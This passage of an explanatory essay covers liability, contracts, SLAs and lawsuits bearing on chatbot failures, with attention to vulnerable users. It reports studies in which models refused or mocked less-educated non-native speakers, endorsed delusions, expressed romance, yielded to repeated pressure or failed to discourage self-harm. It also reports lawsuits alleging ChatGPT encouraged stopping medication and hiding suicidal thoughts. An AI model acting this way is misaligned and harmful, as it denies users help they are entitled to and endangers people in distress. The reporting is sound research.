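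Suppose an assistant is sold for a flat yearly fee and each interaction carries 1 cent of expected harm. An undecided customer with five interactions a week loses $2.60 a year to failures, and a committed customer with 200 a week loses $104. Halving the failure rate would save the undecided customer $1.30 a year and the committed customer $52, but the developer can raise the price by only $1.30 before the undecided customer leaves.

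Hua and Spier find that firms provide too little safety when the users who are harmed most often still value the product most after accounting for that harm. The firm also disclaims liability in this case, because an undecided buyer would pay little for compensation that would mostly go to other people. They mention heavy users of Facebook and Amazon, who gain more from these services but are more exposed to data leaks. An isolated person who talks to a chatbot for hours a day may be in a similar position.

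A firm with no liability can also spend too much on safety. This happens when the undecided buyers are the ones hurt most by failures, such as a user who is thinking of cancelling because an assistant keeps misunderstanding her English. In Hua and Spier's model, the firm would choose to accept liability and would then spend the right amount.

In the earlier pricing example, the right amount to spend on safety was 1 cent per interaction. If the undecided buyer faces a quarter of the average risk, a monopolist spends only 0.5 cents, the same as if all its buyers perceived a quarter of the true risk. If buyers also perceive only 1% of their own risk, spending falls to 0.05 cents and the failure rate rises to one in 50,000. If all the failures fall on 0.1% of users and the undecided buyer isn't one of them, that buyer will pay nothing for safety.

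Competition helps here, since a rival can try to win the committed customers with a safer product at a higher price. Miceli and colleagues assume perfect competition, so they can study misperception without the undecided-buyer problem. In their model, people differ in how badly a failure would hurt them. If buyers know their own susceptibility and judge the failure rate correctly, it is best for them to bear their own losses, because the people the product would hurt most then stay away. Strict liability would draw some of these people back into the market, since they would expect compensation.

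When buyers underestimate the failure rate, the people most susceptible to harm make the biggest error in absolute terms. If everyone perceives only 1% of the risk, a person facing 1 cent of expected harm per interaction underestimates it by just under a cent, while a person facing 10 cents underestimates it by 9.9 cents. No liability rule then gives the ideal result, but negligence works better if the misperception is mild and strict liability if it is severe.

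The argument for leaving losses with buyers also depends on buyers knowing that they are susceptible. Miceli and colleagues give food allergies as an example, and people with a serious allergy usually know about it. A person at the start of a manic episode may not recognize their susceptibility, because they may feel better than ever.

### Language, education and disability

Real failures are unlikely to be as concentrated as in the example, but researchers have found that some groups get worse answers than others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography of the user before each question. On the misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated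 and for those described as non-native English speakers. On the science questions, GPT-4's declines were too small to distinguish from chance.

Claude refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no user biography. It sometimes refused questions that it answered correctly for other users. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and one reply imitated broken English.

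These models are now old, and the test was artificial. Language models wrote most of the biographies, which exaggerated the traits, and people don't usually introduce themselves before a multiple-choice question. Recent results suggest that refusals, at least, have become rare. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), 20 models responded to 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, Claude Fable 5 refused three, and the other 18 refused none. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports no refusals, whatever identity the user disclosed. But neither study repeats the 2024 experiment. A model that refused none of the 610 conversations could still have a refusal rate of one in 200, or refuse a small group of users much more often.

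Current models still do worse when users write in weak English. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used software to rewrite questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in the style of English beginners from eight first-language backgrounds. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 85.7% to between 69% and 74%, so its error rate roughly doubled. Severe typos in standard English reduced accuracy only to 80.8%. The software may have made some questions harder for anyone to understand.

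The effect looks smaller on everyday writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English of varying quality and tested 34 open-weight models on them. They scored the requests from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and spelling. A one-point improvement in one of these qualities went with responses that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Responses from models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they did copy poor organization and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is weak may therefore get a weaker application. The study covered only first replies, which users can ask the model to improve.

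*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) found that models did better on reading comprehension tests in Spanish and Italian than in English, and that their scores in Greek and Japanese were consistently low.

The market argument is fairly strong for language, because most people are not native English speakers and a developer that wants to grow has to serve them. It is weaker for smaller groups. *AccessEval* (2025) compared neutral queries with versions that mentioned a disability. Response quality fell by more than 42% when the query mentioned a mobility impairment, and factual accuracy fell by 48% when it mentioned a speech impairment. Some answers recommended tools meant for a different disability. Part of the decline may occur because the queries that mention a disability are harder to answer, since good advice has to take the disability into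 account.

Agents also work better for some users than for others. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models that operate a computer on a user's behalf, with requests adapted to different kinds of user. All nine completed less of the work than with the original requests, and the drop was about one and a half times as large for older users as for experts. The people who write benchmarks and try out new software for their firms tend to be experts.

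### People in distress and long conversations

The same answer can be more dangerous for one user than for another. A suggestion to skip meals may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. An AI judge rated the safety of the answers for a generic user, then for specific people whom health and finance professionals had described. For highly vulnerable people, the average rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with low vulnerability, the answers were rated at least as safe as for the generic user.

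The researchers didn't check the judge against human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it was in the expected direction for all three models in both subjects. A developer that rates answers for an average user will therefore overlook some of the harm.

*CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to suicidal people from different groups by adding a sentence such as "I'm disabled" or "I'm an immigrant" to real social-media posts. Across six models, most of them small, this made little overall difference to whether the model recognised the risk of suicide, offered crisis resources or refused to help. But several models more often attributed the distress to hardships they associated with a marginalised identity, even though the writer hadn't made that connection. For example, a disabled woman who has just lost her job might get a kind reply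 that focuses on the hardships of disability instead of the job loss.

The length of a conversation may matter more than these disclosures. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Models received part of a conversation, ending with a user message, and an AI judge assessed their replies. When 350 earlier messages were added, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A test that uses only short conversations would miss this increase.

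Moore and colleagues' rates don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations where the original chatbot had behaved badly. Its earlier replies may also have made the tested models behave worse than they otherwise would have. The rates are more useful for comparing models. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But newer and larger models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviours, such as expressing romantic affinity, in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

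Anxious users may also cause failures by asking the same question in different ways. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that a model becomes less committed to its initial answer when a user keeps raising alternatives. A healthy person who checks a symptom once may get the right answer, while someone with severe health anxiety keeps asking until the model agrees that something is wrong.

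### Few complaints and little revenue

In the example, members of the affected group encounter the failure about once a year, which is often enough to prompt complaints. But few complaints will reach the developer if these people are less likely than others to recognise the failure. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that misinformation may reach the people least able to identify it. Someone with weak English may also struggle to describe the problem in a report, and has probably never seen the better answers that fluent speakers get.

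Harm is particularly hard to trace to a chatbot when the person was already unwell. If a man stops taking his medication after talking to one for weeks, his family may blame the illness, and they may be right. The transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged him, but not what he would have done without it.

Even if everyone in the group recognised the failure and left, the developer would lose little money. Suppose one in 20 users pays $240 a year, and the same share pays in the affected group. The developer would lose $14.4 million a year if the whole group left. At $1,000 per failure, the group's own losses would be $1.25 billion a year, about 87 times as much. If fewer of them paid, the developer would lose even less. Losing a free user may cost it some advertising revenue or a future subscription, but it also saves the cost of running the model for them.

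Vulnerable people may instead be good customers. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours each day is likely to reach the limits of a free account, and may pay for more. If the affected 0.1% had ten times as many interactions as other users, they would account for about 1% of all use, and a developer that charged by use would lose about 1% of its revenue if they left. But people who are strongly attached to a chatbot are probably the least likely to leave, so a developer has little commercial reason to spend money on keeping them.

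Another company could try to sell the group a safer product. Avoiding the failure would be worth about $1,040 a year to each of the group's 1.2 million members, which could support a profitable business. This could work for people with a disability, who know what they need and can recommend products to one another. It is much less likely to work for people who don't know they are at risk.

### Protections for particular users

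An AI developer can respond differently to different people, whereas a carmaker usually has to sell every buyer of a model the same brakes. Miceli and colleagues similarly assume that a firm chooses one level of safety for everyone. Suppose an extra check costs 1 cent per interaction. Checking all 24 billion weekly interactions would cost $240 million, while checking only those of the affected 0.1% of users would cost $240,000. Mistakenly checking 1% of other interactions would add about $2.4 million, bringing the total to about a hundredth of the cost of checking everything.

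OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced protections of this kind. When its system detected signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which spends longer on its answer and, in OpenAI's tests, followed safety rules more consistently. False alarms matter much less here than when a developer reports people to the police, because a user flagged by mistake just gets a slower answer. But the system can't protect users whose distress it doesn't detect. Kempermann and colleagues found that answers remained less safe for vulnerable people than the generic ratings suggested, even when the requests included details that professionals considered important.

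OpenAI also announced parental controls that would let parents link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off features such as memory, and get a notification if the system detected acute distress. Rules for age-appropriate responses would be on by default. Parents who would otherwise forbid their child to use ChatGPT are undecided buyers with a strong interest in safety, so competition may well encourage such features. The controls do little for teenagers whose parents don't set them up, and some of those teenagers are probably among the most vulnerable.

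The announcement came a week after press coverage of a suicidal teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the work was already under way, but the timing suggests publicity mattered more than lost subscriptions. Once a developer has built such protections for one group, it can extend them to others fairly cheaply.

The simplest protection would be to stop serving people who seem vulnerable, but a chatbot may also help them. Goel and colleagues cite research on potential benefits for people in distress, including practical help and a nonjudgmental place to talk at any hour. In the example, cutting off the whole group would prevent 24,000 failures a week but also end nearly 24 million interactions that go well. At $1,000 per failure, the cutoff would do more harm than good if the average interaction was worth more than about a dollar to the user, as it could easily be for someone with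 nobody else to talk to. But if the failure often contributed to a death, a rate of one in 1,000 would be intolerable however useful the other conversations were.

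## Service agreements and paid reliability tiers

Some buyers of AI already pay extra for reliability. Firms that call a model from their own software can buy faster or more dependable access. Several sellers publish what they promise and what they owe if they don't deliver it.

A *service-level agreement* (SLA) is a contract term that promises a level of service, specifies how to measure it, and gives the buyer a credit if the seller misses it. The usual promise is uptime, the share of the month during which the service works. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% uptime permits about 43 minutes of outage before the seller owes a credit. At 99.5% the allowance is 3 hours 36 minutes, and at 95% it is 36 hours.

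### What the sellers promise

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers large firms reserved capacity on one model for at least 30 days, with 99.9% uptime and a minimum speed, such as 50 tokens per second for GPT-5.5. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.) OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a pay-as-you-go alternative, called priority processing until July 2026, which has the same uptime but a minimum speed only on older models. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes a Priority Tier that "targets" 99.5% uptime. Anthropic no longer sells this tier to new customers, and its standard service has "best-effort availability".

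Cloud companies also sell access to models, often ones made by other developers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises 99.9% uptime in its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). Google Cloud promises 99.5% for most Gemini models and 95% for some in its *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and promises 99.9% uptime, according to *The Azure OpenAI SLA and support plans* (2026), a guide by Redress Compliance, a consultancy that negotiates for software buyers.

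| Offer | Promise | Credit if missed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Scale Tier | 99.9% uptime, minimum speed | Depends on the customer's contract | Fixed daily fee, such as $750 per unit of GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI Fast mode | 99.9% uptime, minimum speed on older models | Depends on the customer's contract | Premium over the standard rate |
| Anthropic Priority Tier | Target of 99.5% uptime | None mentioned in Anthropic's description | Capacity commitment of 1 to 12 months |
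| Google Gemini | 99.5% or 95% uptime, minimum speed on some reserved capacity | 10%, 25% or 50% of the month's bill | Uptime promise at the standard rate, premium for priority |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | 99.9% uptime, minimum speed on reserved capacity | 10% or 25% of the month's bill for low uptime | Uptime promise at the standard rate, premium for priority |
| Amazon Bedrock | 99.9% uptime | 10%, 25% or 100% of the month's bill | Uptime promise at the standard rate, premium for priority |

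The premiums for priority can be large, although the figures here come from unofficial sources. Circlo, a technology website, reports that Google charges 75% to 100% more than its standard rate. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post, reports a 75% premium at Amazon, and both sites say that a slower tier called Flex costs half the standard rate. If the blog is right, a firm on Amazon pays 3.5 times as much for a priority answer as for a Flex answer from the same model. AWS's *Capacity and Performance* says that Flex has no SLA.

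These prices support part of the market argument. Firms will pay for reliability they can measure, and sellers have built products to supply it. But a premium doesn't always buy a guarantee. Microsoft warns that it may move priority requests to standard processing when demand for priority peaks, though it then charges the standard rate.

None of these SLAs covers the model's answers or actions. The cloud companies' agreements count errors by the status code that the server attaches to each reply. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. AWS counts only a code of 500 as an error, while Google Cloud counts any code in the 500s. If a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, the reply still has a code of 200 and doesn't count as an error. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, customers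 pay only for requests that return a 200, so they would pay full price for the dangerous answer.

Even if harmful answers counted as errors, rare ones wouldn't earn the buyer a credit. AWS calculates the share of requests that succeed in each five-minute interval, averages these shares over the month, and owes nothing unless the average falls below 99.9%. With steady traffic, more than one request in 1,000 would have to fail before the buyer got a credit, so a fault that occurs once in a million requests is a thousand times too rare to trigger one.

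Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. If 4% of requests failed at every moment of the month, Google would record perfect uptime, whereas AWS would owe a 25% credit. Google also judges its speed promise by the median speed in each five-minute interval, so almost half of the responses could be extremely slow without a breach.

### Why outages are easier to price

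Many people notice outages and report them on the website Downdetector. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, a network-testing company, of 3.72 million American reports to the site from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. The reports concerned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and two cloud services, AWS and Azure. On 2 December 2025 alone, people filed roughly 68,000 reports about ChatGPT.

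Ookla counted a day as a serious disruption when a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. By that measure, the four AI products had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude had 39. Claude's share of those days doesn't measure its share of users' problems. Hardly anyone reported Claude problems in early 2025, which lowers its median, so some of the later days may reflect a growing number of users. A buyer can also consult Anthropic's own status data. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that software developers could access Claude about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, which means roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute calls this substandard for business software and says it could affect which provider firms choose.

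Four features of an outage make such comparisons, and credits, possible. The buyer notices it at once, because the software stops working. It affects many customers at the same time, so each can confirm that the fault isn't their own. It has a start and an end, which both sides can find in their records. And the two sides rarely disagree about whether an error message counts as a failure.

Most tail failures have none of these features. The 24,000 failures a week in the earlier example happen one at a time, to people who don't know about each other. Even if every victim filed a report, the steady flow of about 3,400 reports a day would raise the product's median on Ookla's measure and never register as a disruption.

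Slow answers fall between the two, because the buyer notices the delay but needs measurements to prove it. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI "Priority" Tier SLA*, a customer asked how to measure the speed of the priority service. An OpenAI employee replied that the speed guarantee depended on the customer's contract and was typically limited to larger customers, and that the company was working on a dashboard to show the figures.

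Redress Compliance says one of its founders ran between 12 and 18 reviews of Azure OpenAI contracts in 2024 and 2025. Buyers spent most of their negotiating time on the 99.9% figure, but in every later incident that caused measurable damage, the service had kept responding and had become very slow. The consultancy sells advice on such contracts, and firms may not have recognised damage from wrong answers. Still, its experience suggests that buyers negotiate over what is easy to count, even when the damage comes from something else.

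### Credits, caps and disclaimers

When a credit applies, its size depends on the buyer's bill, not the buyer's loss. A 10% credit on a $10,000 monthly bill is $1,000, whether the outage cost the buyer $50 or $5 million. The credit also doesn't rise smoothly with the length of the outage. Redress Compliance calculates that a customer with a $180,000 monthly Azure OpenAI bill would get the same $18,000 credit for a 95-minute outage as for a six-hour one.

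The buyer also has to claim the credit. AWS requires the dates and times of the errors and the request logs that document them. It normally applies the credit to future bills, so a customer who leaves may get nothing. AWS and Google make the credit the buyer's only remedy for poor service under the SLA. In two of Redress Compliance's reviews, the claim deadline passed before anyone had assembled the paperwork.

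Even small credits could do a lot of good if they applied to harmful behaviour. In the earlier pricing example, if a developer owed $1,000 for each $10,000 failure and had no other reason to prevent it, its product would fail about a third as often as when the developer relies on buyers who perceive 1% of the risk. The exclusion of harmful answers from credits therefore matters more than the credits' low value.

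The rest of the contract gives the customer little protection. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides its services and the models' outputs "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and tell their own users to check factual claims independently. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. These limits apply to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, OpenAI's business customers can also recover no more than a year's payments.

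For a customer that pays $10,000 a month, the cap is $120,000. A $10,000 loss is well below that, so the bigger obstacle to recovering it is the disclaimer, which means the seller never promised a correct answer. The cap matters most for the worst failures. If a failure caused $50 million of direct losses, the customer could recover at most 0.24% of them under the contract.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases. If an agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of ten, the user is supposed to raise the error with the bank or payment provider. The terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare tell professionals to always verify its information.

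There is a reasonable case for such terms. A developer charges the same price per token to a firm that writes greeting cards and one that checks aircraft parts, often without knowing which is which. The customer knows what is at stake and can add a human check where a mistake would be expensive. If the developer had to cover every loss, the greeting-card firm would pay for the aircraft firm's risk through higher prices.

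That argument works for losses the customer can prevent. It is weaker for a rare fault in the model, because only the developer can remove it through training and people check less carefully when failures are rare. Dividing responsibility would make more sense than giving it all to one side, but the parties would then need to establish what caused each failure.

### Indemnities, warranties and audits

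Developers do accept responsibility for one kind of model behaviour, producing output that infringes copyright. They offer some customers an *indemnity*, a promise to defend the customer and pay the damages if someone claims that the model's output infringes their rights. Anthropic's indemnity for paying business customers covers intellectual-property claims over both outputs and training data, and is exempt from the liability cap. OpenAI offers one to firms that call its models from their own software and to customers of its Enterprise products.

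Copyright claims are much easier to cover in a contract than bad advice. Rights holders have a financial reason to look for copying, and they tell the customer when they find it. Courts can use rules that long predate chatbots to decide whether infringement occurred. The developer also has some control over the risk, since it chooses the training data and can filter outputs. An uncapped promise to cover these claims gives it a reason to use that control.

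Even this promise has wide exceptions. OpenAI's doesn't apply if the customer modified the output, combined it with other companies' products, ignored the relevant safety features or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from the customer's modifications. A careful marketing department that rewrites a chatbot's draft before publishing it may therefore weaken its protection.

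Payment by results seems to go further, because the seller earns nothing from a failure that the buyer detects, but it gives the seller little incentive to prevent rare failures. Some sellers of customer-service chatbots charge for each case resolved instead of each token used. If the price is $1 per case, a seller whose chatbot fails in one case out of ten loses a tenth of its potential revenue, which is a strong incentive to improve. If the chatbot fails once in a million cases, the seller loses $1 per million cases, even if the failure costs the buyer $10,000.

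The seller may not lose even that dollar, because it might count a case as resolved when the customer doesn't ask for a human or come back within a few days. A customer who is wrongly told by the chatbot that they aren't entitled to a refund may do neither. The seller would then be rewarding a response because the customer believed it, as with thumbs-up ratings.

Under an accuracy warranty, a developer could promise that 99% of answers will be correct, and the developer and customer could check 1,000 answers each month. This would put a price on common errors, but a sample that small would almost never contain a one-in-a-million fault. A warranty that paid a fixed amount for each specified severe failure would cover rare faults better. The parties would have to define those failures in advance and agree on who judges them. The developer would also want protection against customers who write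 careless instructions or provoke a failure in order to collect the payment. An insurer backing the warranty would face the same difficulties.

A contractual right to audit would give buyers some of the information they lack. The customer, or an auditor it trusts, could inspect the developer's tests and its records of failures across all users, which even a large customer can't get from its own logs. Confidentiality would limit what the auditor could see. Anthropic, for example, promises to treat each business customer's inputs and outputs as confidential. But failure counts would reveal much less than conversations, and they would be more useful for choosing between products. An audit is expensive, though, and a customer that pays for one can't charge the others who benefit if it leads to a fix.

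### Who can bargain

Households and most small firms accept the standard terms or go without the service. *How to reach a human at OpenAI support regarding high latency*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes a help page that invites firms to contact the sales team once they spend about $10,000 a month. OpenAI's Scale Tier is open only to enterprise customers, and one unit of GPT-5.5 costs at least $22,500 because the minimum term is 30 days. Third parties can't negotiate because they have no contract with the developer.

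Large customers can ask for more, but their requests don't seem to cover how the model behaves. Redress Compliance expects the uptime percentage to stay fixed and advises buyers to seek a credit for slow answers, notice before Microsoft retires a model, and a fixed price for extra capacity. To guard against a decline in the quality of the model's answers, it recommends that buyers stay on a fixed version and run their own tests before any upgrade, which leaves them to find the failures themselves.

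The firms with the most bargaining power also have enough traffic to detect uncommon faults, so they are the most likely to get stronger promises from developers. Other users benefit if the developer trains a fault out of a shared model, but not if it only compensates the firm that negotiated the promise. Large firms will also bargain over the failures that cost them money. A bank might negotiate a lower rate of misread invoices, but that would not help someone whom the same model encourages to stop taking their medication.

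## Lawsuits and insurance as a later price

A chatbot's user can't negotiate terms with its developer, but if the chatbot encourages them to stop taking their medication, they or their family can sue. In the simplest economic model, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes will spend the right amount on safety, whatever its buyers believe. Courts could therefore make developers pay for failures that buyers overlook. But damages come long after the sale, and most failures never lead to a lawsuit.

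### From a failure to a payment

A developer pays damages for a failure only if the victim notices the harm, attributes it to the AI, sues, wins and collects. The expected payment per failure is the probability that all five steps happen multiplied by the average award.

Suppose one victim in ten notices the harm, one in ten of those traces it to the AI, and one in ten of those sues. Then one victim in 1,000 sues. If 30% of suits succeed and the average award is $3 million, each failure costs the developer $900 on average. If the average harm per failure is $10,000, the developer pays for 9% of the harm.

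A court may award $3 million even if the average harm per failure is $10,000, because the worst cases are the most likely to reach court. Suppose one failure in 1,000 causes a death that a court would value at $3 million, and the others cause about $7,000 of harm each. If every bereaved family sues and nobody else does, the payment is again $900 per failure. The developer has some reason to prevent the deaths, but none to prevent faults that cause only the smaller losses, which make up 70% of the harm.

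The table adds these payments to the earlier pricing example, assuming damages are the developer's only reason to spend money on safety. It leaves out legal costs.

| Share of victims who sue | Damages per failure | Safety spending per interaction | Failure rate | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12,500 | $72 | 0.085 cents | 1 in 85,000 | 11.9 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | $900 | 0.3 cents | 1 in 300,000 | 3.6 cents |
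| 1 in 90 | $10,000 | 1 cent | 1 in a million | 2 cents |

Lawsuits can substantially reduce the total cost even if few victims sue. If one victim in 1,000 sues, the total cost is 3.6 cents per interaction, compared with 10.1 cents when the developer responds only to buyers who perceive 1% of the risk.

The real share may be much lower than one in 1,000. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker's count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. The product in the running example has about 1.25 million failures a year. If 100 suits a year concerned that product alone, one victim in 12,500 would sue, which is the first row of the table. This is only a rough indication because the number of failures is an assumption.

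Developers pay for legal defence as well as damages. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, notes that a defendant with a winning legal argument may still face extensive demands for internal documents and pressure to settle. If each suit cost $1 million to defend and one victim in 1,000 sued, defence would add an average of $1,000 per failure, more than the damages.

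Chat records make it easier to attribute harm to an AI, but only if somebody has a reason to read them. A chatbot's advice may survive word for word, whereas a patient harmed by a drug has no transcript of what the drug did.

### What the plaintiffs claim

In the first well-known case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege in their complaint that ChatGPT urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*). An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that the company's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

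In court, OpenAI denied that its technology had caused Raine's death and said that product liability law did not apply because ChatGPT was a service. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, this was still the company's only legal response to the wave of lawsuits. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, OpenAI also argued that the harm came from use that broke its terms.

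Two later cases concern physical illness. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he blames ChatGPT's advice for a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. OpenAI replied that it never designed ChatGPT to replace a healthcare provider and that it tells users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance.

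On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, filed the second lawsuit. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* summarises the claims. Wan worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. The suit alleges that ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping it over about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died in February 2026, around two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older model that is no longer available.

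IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes an unusual argument in the Wan complaint. OpenAI's published rules for its models treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit, but give the guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The family's lawyers say this proves that OpenAI knew how to build the protection the patient needed. One would also expect this difference if developers respond to legal risk, since copyright owners look for copying and can afford to sue.

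People and companies that never used the product have sued too. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurance company blames ChatGPT for legal filings by someone who represented themselves in court. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* says the claim treats OpenAI as a provider of professional services and accuses it of practising law without a licence. Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company answered that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In the Tumbler Ridge suits, it argues that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

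Third parties haven't accepted the developer's terms, so they avoid one obstacle that users face when they sue. But they have to show that the developer owed them a duty, and often that it should be liable for something another person chose to do.

### Combining the cases

A single family can't easily show that a fault is part of a pattern. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, helps with this by coordinating 12 California suits against OpenAI, including Raine. One judge manages the early stages of the suits together, so lawyers can share documents and expert witnesses. The plaintiffs who asked for coordination said their cases involved the same product and even the same version. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

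By 1 December, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordinating the suits lets families share the work, which makes it cheaper for each to sue, but it can also slow a case down. Raine's father opposed coordination, and Murphy's order paused every case until a coordination judge took over.

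States can sue on behalf of many people at once. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, analyse suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following one by Florida in June. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice, so the suits include losses too small for an individual to take to court. A state also doesn't generally have to prove that a misleading claim caused a particular person's death. If the states win, liability could cover much of the harm that private suits miss.

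### What courts have decided

A plaintiff can rely on strict liability if ChatGPT is a product, but usually has to prove that the company was careless if it is a service. As of December 2026, whether ChatGPT is a product was still central to the California proceeding.

The Garcia case comes closest to an answer, but lawyers describe it differently. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed Garcia's claims about defective design and missing warnings to proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court found that the chatbot was a product for those claims because they concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so it did not establish that the chatbot was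 defective or had harmed anyone.

Character.AI also argued that its chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. The court was not prepared to accept that so early in the case. The defendants then asked to appeal immediately, but the court refused in July 2025, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

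A settlement still counts as a payment by the developer in the calculation above. But a defendant that settles the cases that threaten it most and fights the others can prevent courts from setting an unfavourable precedent. Later plaintiffs then have to argue the same points again, and some will decide it isn't worth the expense.

FIRE's article describes an older case that favours the developers. Two people needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because fear of lawsuits could discourage people from sharing information. FIRE warns that broad liability would make developers restrict useful answers about health or home repairs. A refusal is also a failure for someone who needed the answer. But unlike a book, a chatbot can respond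 to the symptoms a user describes and keep encouraging the user as those symptoms get worse. FIRE accepts that the First Amendment may not protect all of a chatbot's functions in the same way.

Even if judges decide that chatbots are services, developers could still lose lawsuits. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes negligence claims against social media companies in California. In 2023, a court held that the companies' platforms weren't products but allowed the claims to continue. In March 2026, a jury found that Instagram and YouTube had been negligent and that this was a substantial factor in the plaintiff's harm.

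Lawmakers may settle the question for some users. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised directive on defective products now covers software. The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) describes a bill that would make chatbot providers strictly liable for injuries. Neither house of the state legislature had passed it by November. The bill would also prevent providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years, which would protect privacy but could destroy evidence of harm that takes longer to appear.

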